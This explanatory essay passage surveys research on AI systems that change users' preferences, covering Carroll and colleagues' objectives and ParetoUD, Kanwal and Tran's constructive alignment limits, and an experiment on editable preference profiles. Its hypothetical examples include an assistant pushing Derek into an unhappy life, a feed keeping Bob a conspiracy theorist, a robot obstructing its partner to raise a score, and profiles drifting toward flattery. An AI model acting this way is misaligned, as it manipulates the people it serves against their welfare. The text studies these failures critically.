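Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would hate it.

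An assistant that maximises reward by Derek's initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there. His original self rates this outcome highly, but once he is a poet he rates it at −10 per step, or −1,000 over 100 steps. The assistant gets no reward for changing his preferences, but it changes them anyway because the new preferences come with the life his original self wanted.

Natural-shift preferences don't help Derek. Without the assistant he would have kept his ambition, so his natural preferences are the same as his initial ones. Treating the ambition as his true preference doesn't help either.

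The assistant isn't obviously wrong about Derek. Some people would choose an unhappy life as a poet over a happy one as something else, and might resent an assistant that talked them out of it. But an objective that counts only his initial preferences gives no weight to his unhappiness, however bad it gets.

A system that serves a person's initial preferences can also prevent change that the person would welcome. If a system learns Bob's preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will keep showing him conspiracy videos. If he lost his belief in the conspiracies, the system would act to restore it. Asking him again every year might not help, because the system would have spent the year keeping him as he was.

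The choice of objective can even reverse the direction of influence. Carroll and colleagues imagine a person and a robot making soup together in the video game *Overcooked*. Each soup needs three onions and one plate. The person at first enjoys only handling plates, but she comes to enjoy whichever job she does.

A robot that maximises her real-time reward might block the plates until she gives up and carries onions, because once she enjoys carrying onions, each soup gives her three enjoyable deliveries instead of one. A robot that maximises reward by her initial preferences might block the onions so that she never starts to like them. Both robots obstruct her to increase a score based on her own preferences.

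### Why unanimous approval can leave only inaction

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, and it is the only one of the eight that guarantees no self does worse than it would if the system did nothing. The "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability", which requires that

expected reward of the policy, by θ ≥ expected reward of inaction, by θ, for every θ the person could reach

As before, θ is a cognitive state. "Pareto" means that, among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another.

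This rule permits influence when every self approves. For example, a viewer who cares little about cooking might become a keen baker. If both selves would prefer that the feed teach her to spot fake news, it could do so, even though this would change how she judges videos.

In Bob's case, only inaction passes. It always passes because it can't be worse than itself. Any plan that includes even one conspiracy video is worse than inaction by the original Bob's standards, so it fails. The later Bob would much rather see the videos, but his preference can't override the original Bob's.

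By the same reasoning, an AI trainer can't nudge Diana off the couch, because the tired Diana objects, even though she will be glad of the nudge an hour later. A system that can change people in more ways must satisfy more selves, including some that will exist only if the system creates them, so this rule may allow a more influential system to do less.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action can pass, the builders should reconsider whether to build the system at all. For a feed, the result also depends on what the builders count as inaction. If they count keeping the present feed as inaction, any self that prefers that feed can block an improvement.

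No general formula can permit Diana's nudges and forbid Bob's videos, because the numbers are the same in both cases. Distinguishing them requires other information, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are usually false.

Carroll and colleagues argue that builders can't count on people's feedback to capture everything relevant, so better measurement might not put this information in the numbers, where a critic might say it belongs. They also assumed throughout that the system knew every self's preferences and how its actions would change them, so the conflict between selves would remain even with perfect measurement.

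They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without any theory of how to do it, to help friends whose wishes change. They also acknowledge that their model can't directly express preferences about being changed. For example, Diana might want to become someone who enjoys exercise, and her opinion on that seems more relevant than how she scores each nudge.

### Governing how preferences change

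*Constructive Alignment*, by Kanwal and Tran, centres on the idea that people partly form their preferences by interacting with the world, including the tools they use and the questions they answer. A system that tries to find out what someone wants therefore also helps to shape it. Kanwal and Tran argue that designers should govern how preferences change rather than avoid influencing them.

They describe preferences in four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and abstract values. Clicks mostly reveal immediate wants. A viewer may want another video while also aiming to be asleep by eleven, thinking of herself as a reliable colleague and valuing her health.

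Their model also separates what the algorithm does from how the designers set up the interaction. On X, for instance, the algorithm picked the posts, but the designers provided the follow button, which probably helped the algorithm's effects last.

The system then tries to maximise an estimate of the person's well-being over time, subject to five limits:

- Inner coherence: it must not create too much conflict between the layers of her preferences.
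- Reflective endorsement: when she looks back at the end, she must not strongly prefer something else that could easily have happened.
- Bounded influence: her preferences must not move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: it must not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

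These limits can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Both would endorse the outcome afterwards, so reflective endorsement alone would allow the system to convert Bob, just as the final objective does. Epistemic integrity rules this out because the conspiracy videos give Bob false beliefs. The nudges give Diana no false beliefs and leave her pleased with the result, so they could be allowed.

This works because Kanwal and Tran treat beliefs separately from preferences, while Carroll and colleagues combine them in one cognitive state. But separating the two is difficult in practice because a system has to infer both from the same behaviour. It also needs a reliable standard for what is true. Kanwal and Tran therefore apply the limit only to factual errors and advise caution where there is little evidence.

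A harder case is a viewer whose feed slowly gives her a taste for cooking videos. She believes nothing false, feels no conflict, and at the end is happy with how she spends her evenings. Unless the feed is very unsure of what she wants, only bounded influence stands in its way:

influence at time t = distance between her expected preferences under the feed and her expected preferences under the baseline

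The limit caps this distance at each step and also caps its sum over all steps. Suppose her taste for cooking, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches 0.60 with the feed, and the cap at each step is 0.05. If the baseline is a random feed, which would have left her at 0.50, the distance is 0.10 and the feed exceeds the cap. If the baseline is last year's version of the same feed, which would have taken her to 0.58, the distance is only 0.02, which is within the cap.

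Kanwal and Tran do not choose a single baseline. They suggest that minimal intervention may suit some systems, while a human tutor might be the comparison for a teaching system. They also point out that no intervention is a poor baseline for someone whose preferences are already leading her towards addiction or violence.

So the five limits still require designers to choose a reference. Bounded influence needs a baseline, and reflective endorsement relies on the person's judgement after the system has influenced her. Designers also have to decide how much conflict, regret and influence to allow. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that these are value judgements, and say their framework is meant to make them explicit.

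The influence formula also needs work. It compares averages, so a feed that was equally likely to make her love cooking or hate it could register as having no influence. Kanwal and Tran sketch the method but report no experiments, so it isn't known whether a system could measure these quantities well enough to obey the limits.

### Letting people correct what a system inferred

A more modest approach is to show people what a system has inferred about them and let them change it. At present, a viewer who thinks her feed is based on wrong inferences mostly has to correct them through her clicks, for example by skipping videos she would enjoy.

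In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested a way to do this. They start from the problem that two options usually differ in many ways. Someone who picks *The Color Purple* over *Meet the Spartans* may want emotional depth, an older film, or just something she hasn't seen.

In one method, a language model writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then groups the reasons into a short list of dimensions, such as "emotional depth" and "action intensity". The system rates each option on these dimensions and infers from a person's choices how much each dimension matters to them. Because every dimension has a name, the system can state its inferences in words.

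In two experiments, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. One group in each experiment saw no inferences, and the other two saw up to three with each choice. One of these two groups could keep or remove each inference, while the other could move it along a five-level scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love".

The system combined the edits with the choices by finding the weights that minimise

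misfit to her choices + penalty for large weights + μ × squared distance from the weights her edits imply

where μ sets how much the edits count. The table compares this with a model that used the same dimensions and choices but ignored the edits. Accuracy means how often the model predicted a choice that the researchers had left out when fitting it. For the last column, participants compared two summaries of their preferences on a six-point scale, and positive numbers favour the summary that used their edits.

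| Task and type of edit | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Preference for the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or remove | −0.7 (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films, five levels | +2.6 | +1.37 |

Edits helped in three of the four cases. They helped most after only a few choices, when the system had little other information. The named dimensions mattered more than the edits. In the groups that saw no inferences, replacing random dimensions with the same number of named ones raised accuracy by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

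In the third row, people clearly preferred one summary even though it predicted their choices no better. Someone's approval of her profile doesn't show that it is accurate, just as a thumbs-up for a chat assistant doesn't show that its answer is accurate. A company that judged its profiles by how much users liked them might end up writing flattering ones.

The gains in accuracy also depend on μ. The value used during the sessions gave the edits too much weight. For this analysis, Wojtowicz and colleagues chose a value after the sessions by testing each candidate on participants whose data they had not used to select it. A new subject area would need its own pilot study.

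Seeing the inferences may have affected people's choices. A participant who has just confirmed that she likes emotional films might pick another one to be consistent, which would make her edits look more predictive than they were. The experiments didn't test for this, and typical sessions lasted only 10 to 14 minutes.

Corrections work best when the system has misread someone. If a feed has instead given a viewer a taste for bread videos, she will see "loves baking" in her profile, agree with it and leave it there. The feed could keep dated copies of her profile and let her choose whether it should follow this year's or last year's, but she would still be making that choice with this year's preferences.
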